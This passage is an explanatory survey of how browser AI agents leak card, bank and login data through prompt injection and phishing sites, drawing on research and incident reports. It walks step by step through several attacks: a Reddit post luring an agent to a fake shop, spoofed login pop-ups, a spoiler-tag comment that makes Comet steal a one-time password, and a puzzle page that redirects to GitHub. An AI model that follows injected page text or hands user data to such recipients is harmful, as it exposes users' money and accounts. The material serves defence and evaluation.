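# How AI agents leak financial data to malicious websites, and how to prevent it

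## What the agent holds and what counts as a leak

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out with tools. A browser agent does this on the web by reading pages, clicking, typing and navigating, often in accounts where the user has already signed in. Perplexity's Comet browser and Google's Chrome both have one built in.

An agent that shops, pays bills or edits a company's spreadsheets needs financial data, such as card and bank details, account credentials, tax identifiers, transaction records and confidential accounts. It also reads pages written by strangers, and the text on those pages can change what it does next. A leak happens when financial data reaches a recipient whom neither the user nor the data's owner authorised to receive it. Some defences train the model, while others use the software around it to limit what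 the model can read and where it can send data.

### A shopping agent at work

Suppose a user wants a particular kettle for under £60 and asks a browser agent to check that their bank account can cover it, find the best price, order it and file the confirmation email. The user has saved a card number with the agent so that it can pay at unfamiliar shops. The browser is already logged in to the user's bank and email accounts, so the agent can use both without entering a password.

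Browser agents work in a cycle described in *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on information-flow control (labelling data by trustworthiness and permitted readers, then checking the labels before every action). The agent observes the state of the page, uses its context to choose its next action, acts, and repeats until it has finished or needs the user. The context is everything the model can read when it chooses: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and earlier observations and actions. An observation is usually a screenshot or an accessibility snapshot, a text outline of the page in which each button and field has a reference. The model outputs an action such as "click element 12", and the harness, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, performs the click and returns a fresh snapshot.

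To buy the kettle, the agent first opens the bank page, which puts the balance and recent payments in its context. It then reads search results, two or three shops' pages, and a product page with customer reviews. At checkout it fills in the card number. Finally it opens the inbox to find the confirmation, which also adds the subject lines of unrelated messages to the context. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the same context now holds a bank balance, a card number and several paragraphs by unknown reviewers.

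### Where the financial data comes in

In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial agents that already held private data, including a card number, before they opened a web page. Anthropic's Computer Use agent had the data in its system prompt. MultiOn, a web agent that its makers have since disabled, had it in long-term memory, which carries information from one task to the next. Li and colleagues point out that a card number given for one purchase may stay in that memory long afterward, and that users cannot inspect the memory to check.

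An agent can also get financial data from files the user attaches, such as notes, a list of logins or a spreadsheet of company accounts. The rest comes from signed-in pages, often without anyone intending it. Zverev and colleagues give the example of a shop page where a line about the user's saved card appears near a hostile customer review. An ordinary agent receives both in one snapshot.

Data tends to stay in the context once it is there. Browser agents keep a history of instructions, observations and responses because they need to remember earlier pages for tasks such as comparing two prices. As a result, payment details that an agent processed on one site can remain available to it after it moves to another, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. The kettle agent needed the bank balance only to answer one yes-or-no question, but the balance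 may still be in the context when the agent reads the reviews.

Anyone auditing an agent should also list what the model could bring into its context with one more action. An open bank session belongs on that list, since the model needs no password to load a statement. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Chrome's model has no direct access to stored passwords and that the browser's password manager signs in only after the user confirms. This keeps the password out of the context, but the account page that appears after sign-in can still enter it.

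### A leak depends on the recipient

A shopping agent has to enter card numbers into web forms to do its job. Entering one becomes a leak when the form is on a fake copy of the shop's site, so a definition of a leak has to consider who receives the data. Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *CredLeakBench* tests agents against phishing (messages and sites that impersonate a real service), observe that a user who delegates a task also delegates the security decision of whether the destination asking for the data may have it.

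Formally, each service *b* has a set *A(b)* of destinations authorised to receive its data. In the benchmark, *A(b)* contains only the service's official hostname, reached over a valid encrypted connection. The agent leaks data if it submits data belonging to *b* to a destination outside *A(b)*.

Authorisation therefore applies to a specific piece of data going to a specific recipient. The shop may receive the card number but not the bank balance, so an agent that pastes the balance into the shop's "notes for the seller" box has leaked it, even if the merchant is honest. An agent can also leak data without leaving the website that holds it. Zverev and colleagues give the example of an agent that posts confidential account information in a public comment on that site, where anyone reading the comments can see it.

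Sending data to an impostor is also a leak when the user supplied the link by mistake. In one part of the benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues, the user gives the agent a link and asks it to sign in to a named service there. If the link leads to an impostor, they still count the submission as a leak. That seems right, because the user authorised the named service and only believed that the link led to it.

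Some leaks involve no attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a page that embeds a second site in a frame. The user asks the agent to write a summary of the page in a text box, and the agent summarises everything visible, including the private contents of the frame. The researchers call the place the data comes from (here, the frame) the source and the place the agent writes it (the text box) the sink. The same terms apply to deliberate theft.

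Applying this definition in tests requires two rates. The leak rate is the share of test runs on hostile sites in which protected data reached the attacker. The false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate test tasks that the agent failed to carry out. Ahmed and colleagues identify leaks by matching the values an agent submitted against the synthetic records they gave it, since the agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. They count a legitimate task as a false refusal when the agent submits no form, whether it declined openly or got sidetracked. Neither rate means much alone, because an agent that never submits a form has a leak rate of zero but a false-refusal rate of 100%.

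### Instructions and page text in one stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. The system prompt, the request for a kettle and a stranger's review all arrive in the same sequence. According to Willison (2025) in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but their weakness is that they cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

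Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and a carelessly written program passes it to the database to run. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database from treating a visitor's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no equivalent place for a barrier, because they only predict the next token and don't separate data from instructions. Marking page text as data, or training the model to favour its system prompt, tries to add that separation from outside. He thinks these measures can lower the risk, but that there is a good chance nobody will ever eliminate it.

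Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing text in content the agent will read, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attack is indirect because the attacker doesn't need access to the agent. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV that tells the recruiter's screening system to approve it. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) was an early systematic study of the attack and demonstrated it on purpose-built applications and Microsoft's Bing Chat.

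People often confuse indirect injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing output that its maker forbids. In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the trick comes from what OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes as a third party to the conversation.

### Three conditions for theft by injection

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", attributes this kind of data theft to three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image an attacker could have created), and a way to send data out. The kettle agent has all three. It has the card number and the bank session, it reads reviews and email, and it can send data out by submitting a form, opening a web address with data written into it, or making the browser request an image from someone else's server.

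The theft fails if any one of these is missing. A hostile review may still mislead an agent that browses from a clean profile with no card and no open sessions, but the agent has nothing worth stealing. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* described a similar logged-out mode, in which the agent used none of the user's existing cookies. (OpenAI has since withdrawn the Atlas browser, as its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* explains.) An agent that reads only text the bank wrote has data and a way to send it, but never sees a stranger's instructions. An agent that can read everything but send nothing can't leak the card number.

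In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running collection of such incidents, Willison judges that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove. He considers untrusted content hard to exclude because it can reach the agent in so many ways. Chrome's design limits both. Parker describes hiding embedded frames from the model when they come from sites unrelated to the task, and restricting the web addresses that the model composes to known public ones, because a made-up address can carry private data. These measures don't remove either condition completely. For example, the agent still reads the reviews on the shop's own page, which are untrusted content.

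A shopping agent needs all three, because it must read strangers' pages to find the kettle, hold a card to pay for it, and send the card number to the seller. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid combining all three, which would rule out the errand as the user gave it. A designer can still keep the three apart in time, for instance by keeping the card number out of the agent's context while it reads reviews and having separate software fill in the number at checkout.

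Willison's conditions apply to data theft, but an injected instruction can also do other damage. If it makes the agent order ten kettles on the saved card, the user loses money even if the attacker receives no secret data.

### Where the attacker can stand

Zverev and colleagues give the attacker three positions, and Parker's account of Chrome names the same three routes.

The attacker may run a whole site, such as a fake kettle shop, and control all its text, its form fields and the server that collects the answers. Such a site may not need to inject instructions, because an agent that has come to buy something expects a payment form. The attacker's page can also be on a respectable company's domain. Wang and colleagues point out that whoever creates a Google Form decides everything on it. They treat a fully compromised legitimate site the same way.

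The attacker may instead post on a site the user trusts, for example by leaving a product review where the kettle agent is shopping. Such an attacker usually controls only some text or an image and cannot alter the checkout page, but the agent receives the review in the same snapshot as the shop's own content. Anyone who knows the user's email address can also put text in the inbox, which the agent will open to look for its order confirmation.

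Finally, the attacker may control an embedded frame on a trusted page, typically an advertisement. Browsers have long protected against this with the same-origin policy, which stops scripts from one origin reading data that belongs to another. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. Two pages share an origin if only their paths differ, but changing http to https, dropping the "www" or using port 8080 instead of 80 produces a different one. The policy stops code in the advertisement from reading the order details on the surrounding page, and code on the fake shop from reading the bank's page in the next tab. However, it applies only to scripts, so an agent that reads both places can still carry data from one to the other.

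### The model's mistake and the system-level flaw

Suppose the kettle agent reads a hostile review and proposes sending the card number to an address it has never visited. That proposal is the model's mistake. It becomes a leak only if the card number was in the context while the agent was just reading reviews, and the browser sends the request without checking the destination or asking the user. Both conditions are system-level flaws, which are weaknesses in permissions, isolation or outbound controls that let a mistake cause a loss.

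The distinction matters because training the model can make the mistake rarer, while the flaws are in ordinary software, where a fixed rule can apply regardless of what the model proposes. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who steers the model has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to rely mainly on safeguards that don't involve a language model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar position by comparing the agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Some callers will deceive the worker, so the company caps refunds. (OpenAI also uses the terms "source" and "sink", but its "source" is the attacker's way of influencing the system.) According to Parker, Chrome's agent must get the user's confirmation before opening a banking site and tries to pause before completing a payment.

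A case Willison recorded in January 2026 involved both a model mistake and a system-level flaw. A user asked Superhuman AI, an email assistant, to summarize recent mail. One message contained an injected instruction, and the assistant followed it, submitting the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, to the attacker's Google Form. The model's mistake was following the instruction, and the system-level flaw was a rule that let the assistant's display load images from Google's documents domain. Google Forms runs on that domain and stores data included in a web address, so a request for an "image" could deliver the emails. Superhuman issued a fix.

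The fake shop is harder to classify. The harness has to let the agent send a card number to some merchant, and a control that blocks all unfamiliar recipients would block the purchase too. Whether the system has a flaw depends on whether it had a reliable way to identify the merchant, apart from the model's own reading of the page.

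## Tracing how injected instructions lead to a leak

Researchers have built several complete attacks in which text on a web page makes an agent send out private data. In the earliest attack described here, by Li and colleagues, the agent already had a card number in its context. In later demonstrations on commercial browsers, the injected text also made the agent fetch data from accounts the user was signed in to. Each attack also relied on a permission or a missing check in the software around the model.

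### A refrigerator shop reached through Reddit

For their February 2025 experiment, Li and colleagues invented an "AI-Enhanced German Refrigerator" and registered a domain for a shop that claimed to sell it, complete with detailed specifications and a data privacy notice. They chose an obscure product so that an agent could find their pages through a search engine without them having to flood busy forums, where real shoppers might have followed the links. They then advertised the refrigerator on Reddit, where anyone can post.

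The attack starts with an ordinary shopping request. The agent searches Google or Reddit and opens the researchers' post, which contains a link to the shop and an instruction to complete the user's request there. It follows the link and finds a form with fields for card details, next to text offering technical specifications and documentation to anyone who completes it. The agent fills in the form using the card number and address in its system prompt. The researchers did not save any of the data entered in the form.

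Splitting the attack across two sites helps the attacker. The Reddit post never mentions card numbers, so moderators have less reason to remove it, and the agent arrives at the shop from a familiar website.

Anthropic's Computer Use agent submitted the private data in 10 of 10 trials when it reached the shop through the Reddit post, and in 0 of 10 when Li and colleagues gave it the shop's link directly. The Reddit trials began with the agent already on the post, so the result doesn't measure how likely a real shopper's agent is to find it. They also varied the posts by adding images or changing the forum's name. The simplest posts, which told the agent to visit the site and had little justification and no images, worked best.

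Two system-level flaws turned the model's mistake into a leak. The card number was in the context while the agent was still reading about refrigerators, and the harness sent it to a domain the user had never mentioned. The form offered documents in return for card details, so it wasn't a checkout. Software that released the card number only for an order the user had approved would have blocked this submission, however the model interpreted the post. An attacker could respond by building a convincing checkout, so the software would also need to verify the merchant's identity.

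Li and colleagues recommend a list of permitted domains, checks on redirects, and asking the user before the agent opens a new domain. A strict list would rule out most small shops. Asking first may not help much either, because someone who wants a refrigerator will probably agree to visit a refrigerator shop. Asking for confirmation just before the agent submits card details gives the user more to judge, because the request can name both the card and the recipient.

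The researchers used the same route to make the agent email a contact saved as "Mom" from the user's Gmail account. One version of the email asked her to send money through Venmo, a payment app, and the other asked for her card details. The agent sent the email in all five runs of each version. The user's login was in the system prompt, and the agent could send mail without the user's approval.

### Did the agent trust Reddit?

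Li and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on agents implicitly trusting established platforms and extending that trust to the sites those platforms link to. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the two routes, because if both worked equally often, a ten-to-nothing split would happen less than once in 10,000 repetitions of the experiment. But the ten Reddit trials all used the same post, so they are weak evidence of how other posts would perform.

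More importantly, giving the agent a direct link changed more than the platform. Only the agent on Reddit saw the post with the instruction to complete the user's request at the shop. The task may have changed too, because an agent asked to shop has a reason to fill in a shop's form that an agent given only a link may lack. A cleaner test would place the same instruction and link on Reddit and on an unknown website, and give the agent the same shopping request both times.

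*Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in other settings, moving the same injected text among 36 kinds of location in coding, tool-use and everyday office tasks. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed unsafe instructions 2.6 times more often on average when they were in a software project's documentation than when they were in its code or data files. The pattern varied between agents. When an injection failed, the agent had usually ignored it rather than explicitly refused.

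So an instruction's location can matter even when its wording stays the same. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation but doesn't confirm it. Programmers expect to find instructions in documentation, so the agent may have responded to the file's purpose rather than to a website's reputation.

Other results suggest that attackers don't need a trusted platform. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source agent frameworks on deceptive pages and reported success rates above 80% for some strategies, such as forging a trusted identity. An attacker can therefore use a familiar name without posting on the real organisation's site. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) cites *Mind the Web*, another test of five web agents, in which injections that fitted the user's task succeeded more than 80% of the time without the attacker first earning the agent's trust by giving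 it genuine help. This kind of trust differs from a platform's reputation, so the result is only partial evidence against Li and colleagues.

A link from a known platform probably helps an attacker, but an auditor shouldn't treat the 0 of 10 result as evidence that agents are safe when they go straight to a hostile site.

The 10 of 10 result is also dated. Anthropic introduced Computer Use in October 2024, and developers have replaced the models of that period several times. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) put injections in the user-editable parts of cloned websites and reported an average success rate of 25% across six models, with 13% for GPT-5 and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. These attacks aimed to divert the agent from its task and did not specifically target card data, so the difference between 100% and 25% doesn't measure how much agents improved.

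### Login prompts that fit many tasks

The refrigerator post worked on an agent that was shopping for a refrigerator, but attackers often don't know what a visiting agent has been asked to do. An attack that works for many tasks would be more useful to them. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one built around signing in, which websites often require and an agent may accept as part of almost any task.

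The attacker copies a real web page and adds a pop-up that makes login look necessary to continue. The agent can dismiss the pop-up with its close button, but if it clicks the login button instead, it reaches a form that the attacker controls. The attacker doesn't know the user's task or which model or framework the agent uses. A language model writes versions of the pop-up based on the page's contents, and the attacker tests them beforehand on two other models that stand in for the victim's agent, discarding the unpromising ones.

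The researchers tested 80 cloned pages with 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as searching for information or comparing content. They gave the agents synthetic personal data as background and ran them on the open-source framework Browser-Use with four models. The agents clicked the false login button in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive data in 86%. When they clicked the button but didn't enter sensitive data, they left the form incomplete, stopped early or returned to the original task.

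Repeated attempts made the attack more reliable. Each page had nine attempts, from three tasks run three times each. With Browser-Use, every page obtained data at least once for each of the four models tested. An attacker whose page gets many visits therefore doesn't need a high success rate per visit.

None of the three frameworks that Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested prevented the attack. With GPT-4o as the model throughout, between 68% and 89% of tasks ended in a leak, depending on the framework. One framework, Skyvern, has a separate validator that checks the agent's progress on the task, but not whether the agent should take a given step at all. The researchers suggest that this may make matters worse, because once the agent accepts the login as part of its task, the validator may help it finish the form.

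The 86% figure applies to agents that have already reached the attacker's copy of a page, and the experiment doesn't measure how often agents reach one. The models tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2) are no longer the newest. Guo, Zhang and colleagues also write, without giving figures, that defences in the user's instructions, the system prompt and the supervision of actions reduced leaks but didn't eliminate them.

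The missing check is whether the login page's address belongs to the service. Ordinary software can do this without judging how persuasive the pop-up is. Guo, Zhang and colleagues also want agents to consider whether the user's task needs a login. That would catch some requests the address check would miss, such as an unnecessary login on a genuine site, but it relies on the agent's judgement about the task, which the pop-up is designed to distort.

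### A summary request that reached the inbox

The agents in these experiments had the private data before the attack. An agent that shares the user's signed-in browser can also retrieve such data during the attack. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described an attack of this kind on Perplexity's Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent.

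In their demonstration, the user asks only for a summary:

1. The user opens a Reddit post and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page. A comment there contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks it.
2. The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address.
3. It starts a new login at a variant of Perplexity's web address. The variant counts as a different domain, which gets around the existing login, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time password.
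4. The agent opens Gmail, where the user is already signed in, and reads the password.
5. It posts the email address and the password as a reply to the comment on Reddit. The attacker reads the reply and can take over the Perplexity account.

The sources were the Perplexity account page and the inbox, and the sink was a public comment on Reddit. The attacker didn't use their own server, so blocking unfamiliar websites would have done little to prevent the leak. The same-origin policy didn't help either, because it restricts only scripts.

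The model's permissions were excessive because clicking a button to summarise one page also let it open other sites, read email and post under the user's name. Comet also didn't ask the user before it published the reply. Removing either the model's access to the inbox or its ability to post without approval would have prevented the leak, even if the attacker fully controlled the model.

Chaikin and Sahib recommend keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and requiring the user's approval for sensitive actions. They also want the browser to distinguish the user's request from page text when it sends both to the model, which Comet failed to do. They add that the browser must still treat the model's output as potentially unsafe.

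Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and two days later Perplexity made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix had worked, and Brave published its account on 20 August. Brave afterwards added that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that Perplexity's head of communications said the company had worked with Brave and fixed the vulnerability. It also reports that two months later Brave found new ways to inject instructions through screenshots.

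In a later post, *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib says that Brave's further disclosures showed the problem affected more than one company. He also says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released its Atlas browser.

Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated the theft of an email address and a one-time password for a Perplexity account. They warned that an agent might also reach banking sites, but they did not demonstrate this. A programmer quoted in Futurism went further than the evidence by saying that browsing Reddit could get your "bank account drained". Stealing emailed codes this way could expose a financial service that uses them for login, but it would not by itself get past a bank's requirement for approval on a separate device.

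### Credentials copied to win a game

LayerX, a browser-security company, found that a hostile page could get credentials from six products by presenting the theft as part of a puzzle, a technique it named BioShocking. The products were OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome.

The user visits the page and asks the agent to solve the puzzle. The puzzle begins with simple arithmetic but accepts only wrong answers, so the agent learns to answer that two plus two is five. Next, the agent has to open another page on the site and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirects to a repository on GitHub, a service for storing software code, where the user is signed in through their employer. The agent copies login credentials for a remote server and enters them as its final answer, which sends them to the attacker.

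LayerX tested the attack with a harmless text file, but says the redirect could lead to anything the user is signed in to. For someone who handles company finances, that could include an accounting system. Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026) describes the target more broadly as saved passwords, session cookies or private tokens, but the demonstration used credentials in a file that the signed-in user could open.

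The agent requested a page on the game's own site, and the site's server then redirected the browser to GitHub. A filter that checked only the address the model requested would have missed the redirect, so the browser has to check the final destination too. None of the products asked the user before reading from the signed-in account or before passing the data to a different site. LayerX argues that asking the user a simple question about copying data from GitHub would have stopped the attack.

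LayerX attributes the result to the fictional setting. It argues that once an agent accepts that wrong answers are right, the agent applies the game's rules to everything it does. This is plausible, but LayerX describes no comparison with a page that made the same request without a game. It also gives no trial counts, so the test shows that the attack worked on all six products, but not how often it works or which product resists it best.

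LayerX is also the source for the vendors' responses. It says OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without a fix, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't reply. Anthropic attempted a fix that LayerX says failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* repeated these claims and said the magazine had contacted each vendor. LayerX sent its reports between October 2025 and January 2026, months before the press coverage in June, so the products may have changed since its tests.

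LayerX also has a commercial interest, since it sells security products for browsers and workplace AI tools and has been acquired by Akamai, a larger internet-security company. The demonstration may still be accurate, but an independent test with repeated runs would be better evidence for choosing between products.

### Thefts outside the laboratory

No public report confirms that text on a web page has made a real user's browser agent hand over card or bank details. The Reddit, LoginTrap, Comet and BioShocking attacks were all demonstrations by researchers.

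This absence is only weak reassurance. A victim who saw a fraudulent charge might never connect it with a form their agent had filled in weeks earlier. The bank would know that the card number was stolen but have no record of the page the agent had read. Unless the agent's maker keeps detailed logs and someone examines them, the theft could look like any other card fraud.

A related type of attack has caused at least one substantial loss. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that an attacker sent a message in Morse code to Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. Grok and a trading bot called Bankrbot then transferred 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency token out of a wallet. The entry gives their value as $150,000 to $200,000 in one place and about $155,000 to $180,000 in another.

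This case shows how an attacker can take money when software turns a model's output into a payment. It was not a leak, since no data was taken, and the attacker wrote to the chatbot directly instead of planting text on a page. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026) identifies two security failures: the injection, and excessive agency, meaning that the system had more power to act than it should have. A spending limit or a person's approval for large transfers could have stopped the payment even after the bots had accepted the message.

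Claims of theft through web pages are harder to assess. Rescana, a security vendor, reports that another vendor, Zscaler, has observed injection attacks on agents in active use, with confirmed cryptocurrency payments to wallets the attackers control. Rescana points to one wallet that received several payments. A payment record shows that money arrived, but not whether an agent or a person sent it. Confirming a theft by injection would require an agent log that shows the hostile page and the payment in the same session.

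## Checking whether the agent hands data to fraudulent sites

A fake shop can collect a card number without hiding instructions for the agent in its pages, because filling in the payment form looks like the next step of the user's task. A fake login page works the same way when the user wants to check an account. A filter that searches for injected instructions finds nothing on either page, because the only problem is who receives the data.

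### Fake shops that pass browser checks

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a case in which the top sponsored Google result for a television on wheels led to a fake store. The store used the name of ALDI, a supermarket chain that didn't sell such a television, and displayed invented trust certificates and counters suggesting that stock was running out. An agent shopping for the television could have followed the same link, and a browser warning might not have stopped it. The paper cites a measurement in which Google Safe Browsing, which warns browsers about dangerous sites, flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites and took 4.5 days on average to do so.

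*Scamlexity*, by the security company Guardio, describes a test of this kind on Perplexity's Comet browser. Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and gave the agent one instruction, to buy an Apple Watch. Safe Browsing was active but didn't block the page, and the agent went through the shop without reacting to several clues that it wasn't Walmart's. According to iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*, Guardio claimed that Comet would complete the purchase, though the fake shop didn't fool it every time. When iTnews tried shopping with Comet, the agent filled a cart but refused to enter payment or personal details.

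Neither test gives a rate. Three research groups have measured rates by running large numbers of sessions on sites they controlled.

### Leak rates on 91 hostile sites

In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave agents a user profile that included a social security number, a payment card and a password. Their benchmark, Scammer4U, has 91 attacker-controlled sites and 10 benign ones. They ran four models for about 7,500 sessions in total and counted a leak when any of these values reached the attacker's server.

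With no privacy guidance, the leak rate ranged from 54.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 93.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. People also found the sites fairly convincing. Sixteen reviewers saw a mix of these sites and captures of real phishing pages, and they told them apart only 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

Some of the hostile sites also contain injected instructions, so the leak rates don't measure plain fraud alone. Most of the sites come in pairs that differ in one feature, which lets the researchers test that feature separately. Leak rates differed by only 1.7 percentage points depending on whether an injection was visible, hidden in the page's code or disguised as a system message. Adding urgency, such as a countdown timer, lowered them by 4.1 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. The first comparison is only between ways of presenting an injection, so it doesn't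 show how many leaks would have happened without one.

Across the whole collection, subtle attacks seemed more dangerous than blatant ones, but the paired sites suggested the opposite. The overall result was misleading because the researchers had happened to put subtle attacks on types of site where agents leaked more often anyway.

Roy and colleagues report a leak rate of 0% on the benign sites, which asked for the same information for legitimate reasons. They conclude that agents don't submit data to every form they encounter, but the 0% is hard to interpret. If a leak requires data to reach an attacker's server, the rate on benign sites would be 0% whatever the agents submitted. If the 0% instead means that the agents withheld the data, they failed tasks they should have completed.

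### Checking the recipient's address

Ahmed and colleagues measure both leaks and false refusals. Each phishing case in CredLeakBench has a legitimate twin with the same service, style of request and security guidance. They invented 15 services, including banks and shops, and made fake copies of their pages with eight kinds of clue to the deception. For most kinds, the only visible difference is in the web address, which might have a misspelled name or the wrong ending, or be a bare IP address. The other kinds include a certificate warning and a page whose branding doesn't match its address.

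In the directed setting, where the user supplies the login link, leak rates across seven models ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. False-refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 13.7%. These rates are averages across four levels of security guidance, two of which help the agent check the address. With no guidance, leak rates were higher, at 31.2% to 86.5%.

Ahmed and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that agents rarely check the destination unless prompted, and treat a link from the user or an email as authorised. To address this, they gave the agent the service's official domain and told it to compare that domain with the page's address before entering credentials. In another condition, they gave the agent a tool that made the comparison. The table lists the leak rate followed by the false-refusal rate for directed logins.

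| Model | No guidance | Official domain supplied | Address-checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% / 25.5% | 12.5% / 1.0% | 12.5% / 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% / 18.8% | 12.0% / 0.0% | 12.5% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% / 0.0% | 25.0% / 0.5% | 14.1% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% / 25.0% | 22.4% / 1.6% | 18.8% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% / 14.1% | 20.3% / 7.8% | 20.3% / 1.6% |
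| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% / 5.2% | 71.9% / 15.6% | 62.5% / 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% / 3.1% | 54.7% / 0.0% | 39.1% / 4.7% |

Supplying the domain reduced leaks for every model and false refusals for five of the seven. False refusals may have fallen because the agents had been declining some genuine logins when they couldn't confirm the address. General advice to act safely, without the domain, did much less. It lowered leak rates by at most 7.8 points and raised Opus 4.8's from 46.9% to 53.6%.

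The improvement may be smaller for well-known companies. Because the benchmark's services are fictional, an agent without the official domain can't know which domain ending a bank called Kestrel Credit uses. It might already know the address of a major real bank from its training, but it could easily know no more about a small merchant's address than about a fictional one.

The second cause is that agents that check the address often compare only the host name and ignore whether the connection is encrypted. In the benchmark, plain HTTP, which is unencrypted, counts as unauthorised even on the correct host. In the directed setting, the five closed models leaked data in 87.5% to 93.8% of the plain-HTTP cases. Opus 4.8 leaked data in 90.6% of them, but in only 9.4% of cases with a misspelled domain.

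This probably explains why many of the best results in the table are close to 12.5%. The eight clues appear equally often, so plain HTTP makes up one eighth, or 12.5%, of the phishing cases. An agent that rejected every false domain but always sent the password over plain HTTP would have that leak rate. A browser could block these submissions with a fixed rule, regardless of the model's output.

Some readers may not count an unencrypted login to the right company as a leak to a fraudulent site. Excluding those cases lowers Sonnet 5's average directed leak rate from 19.9% to about 10%, but Llama's only from 76.7% to about 76%. The main finding still holds, although the gap between the best and worst models widens.

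A successful phishing page may get more than the password. Some scenarios add a "verification" page after the login, and agents that had submitted credentials then entered identity and financial details there.

### Finding the genuine site instead

A phishing email may be about a bill the user really needs to pay. Rejecting the link protects the data but leaves the bill unpaid, so Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether agents could find the genuine site.

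The first tests used an inbox setting, in which the agent holds the user's account details and sorts the mail but isn't asked to sign in. Leak rates were lower than for directed logins, ranging from 1.8% for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 to about 41% for Llama 3.1 8B. False-refusal rates rose to between 43.8% and 88.3%. These refusals are less clearly failures than those for directed logins, because someone who asks an agent to sort their mail may want it to report a genuine account notice and leave the login to them. The benchmark counts this as a false refusal.

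The recovery setting adds a real pending task and a trustworthy way to reach the service, either a full sign-in address in the stored account record or the official domain in an earlier email. The agent succeeds if it sends the correct password to the real site and sends nothing from the user's records to the phishing site.

The best model, GPT-5-mini, succeeded in 27.7% of the 672 cases where recovery was possible. It leaked data in 10.4% and did neither in the remaining 61.9%. Opus 4.8 didn't leak data or recover in any of the cases.

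The agents mostly failed because they didn't attempt the genuine login. In the full set of 768 cases, each model tried and failed at most 12 times. Opus 4.8 instead escalated the problem in 722 cases, which many users would consider a good response to a suspicious bill. Gemini 3.6 Flash was less helpful and ignored the message in 559 cases.

GPT-5-mini recovered in 38.1% of cases when the account record contained the full sign-in address, but in 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an old email and work out the address. The user's wording had a larger effect. The agent recovered in 54.2% of cases when the user stressed urgency, 25.0% when the wording was neutral and 0% when the user asked for caution. Some of the cautious requests can require confirmation before the agent enters sensitive information, so stopping may have been correct.

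Telling agents to use only official domains had mixed effects. It raised Gemini 3.6 Flash's recovery rate from 2.2% to 34.4%, but GPT-5-mini's fell from 28.1% to 26.8%. An agent can leak data even if it reaches the genuine site. Qwen3.5-9B sent data to the phishing site before signing in correctly in 23 cases, and afterward in another 12. A test that stops at the first successful login would miss those 12.

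### Payments on reconstructed scam sites

Wu and colleagues collected websites that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported as scams. Scam sites disappear quickly, so the researchers rebuilt 363 of them as working local copies, along with 53 legitimate sites for comparison. The scams include fake shops, investment schemes and sites that demand a fee to release a prize.

Each task ends with an action such as paying or submitting a password, and the agent counts as deceived if it takes that action. The site must show at least one sign of the fraud before the agent reaches that step. For example, one rental site asks the agent to send a $150 deposit to a private owner, and its terms state that the deposit won't count toward the rent. One agent questioned this payment but still made it.

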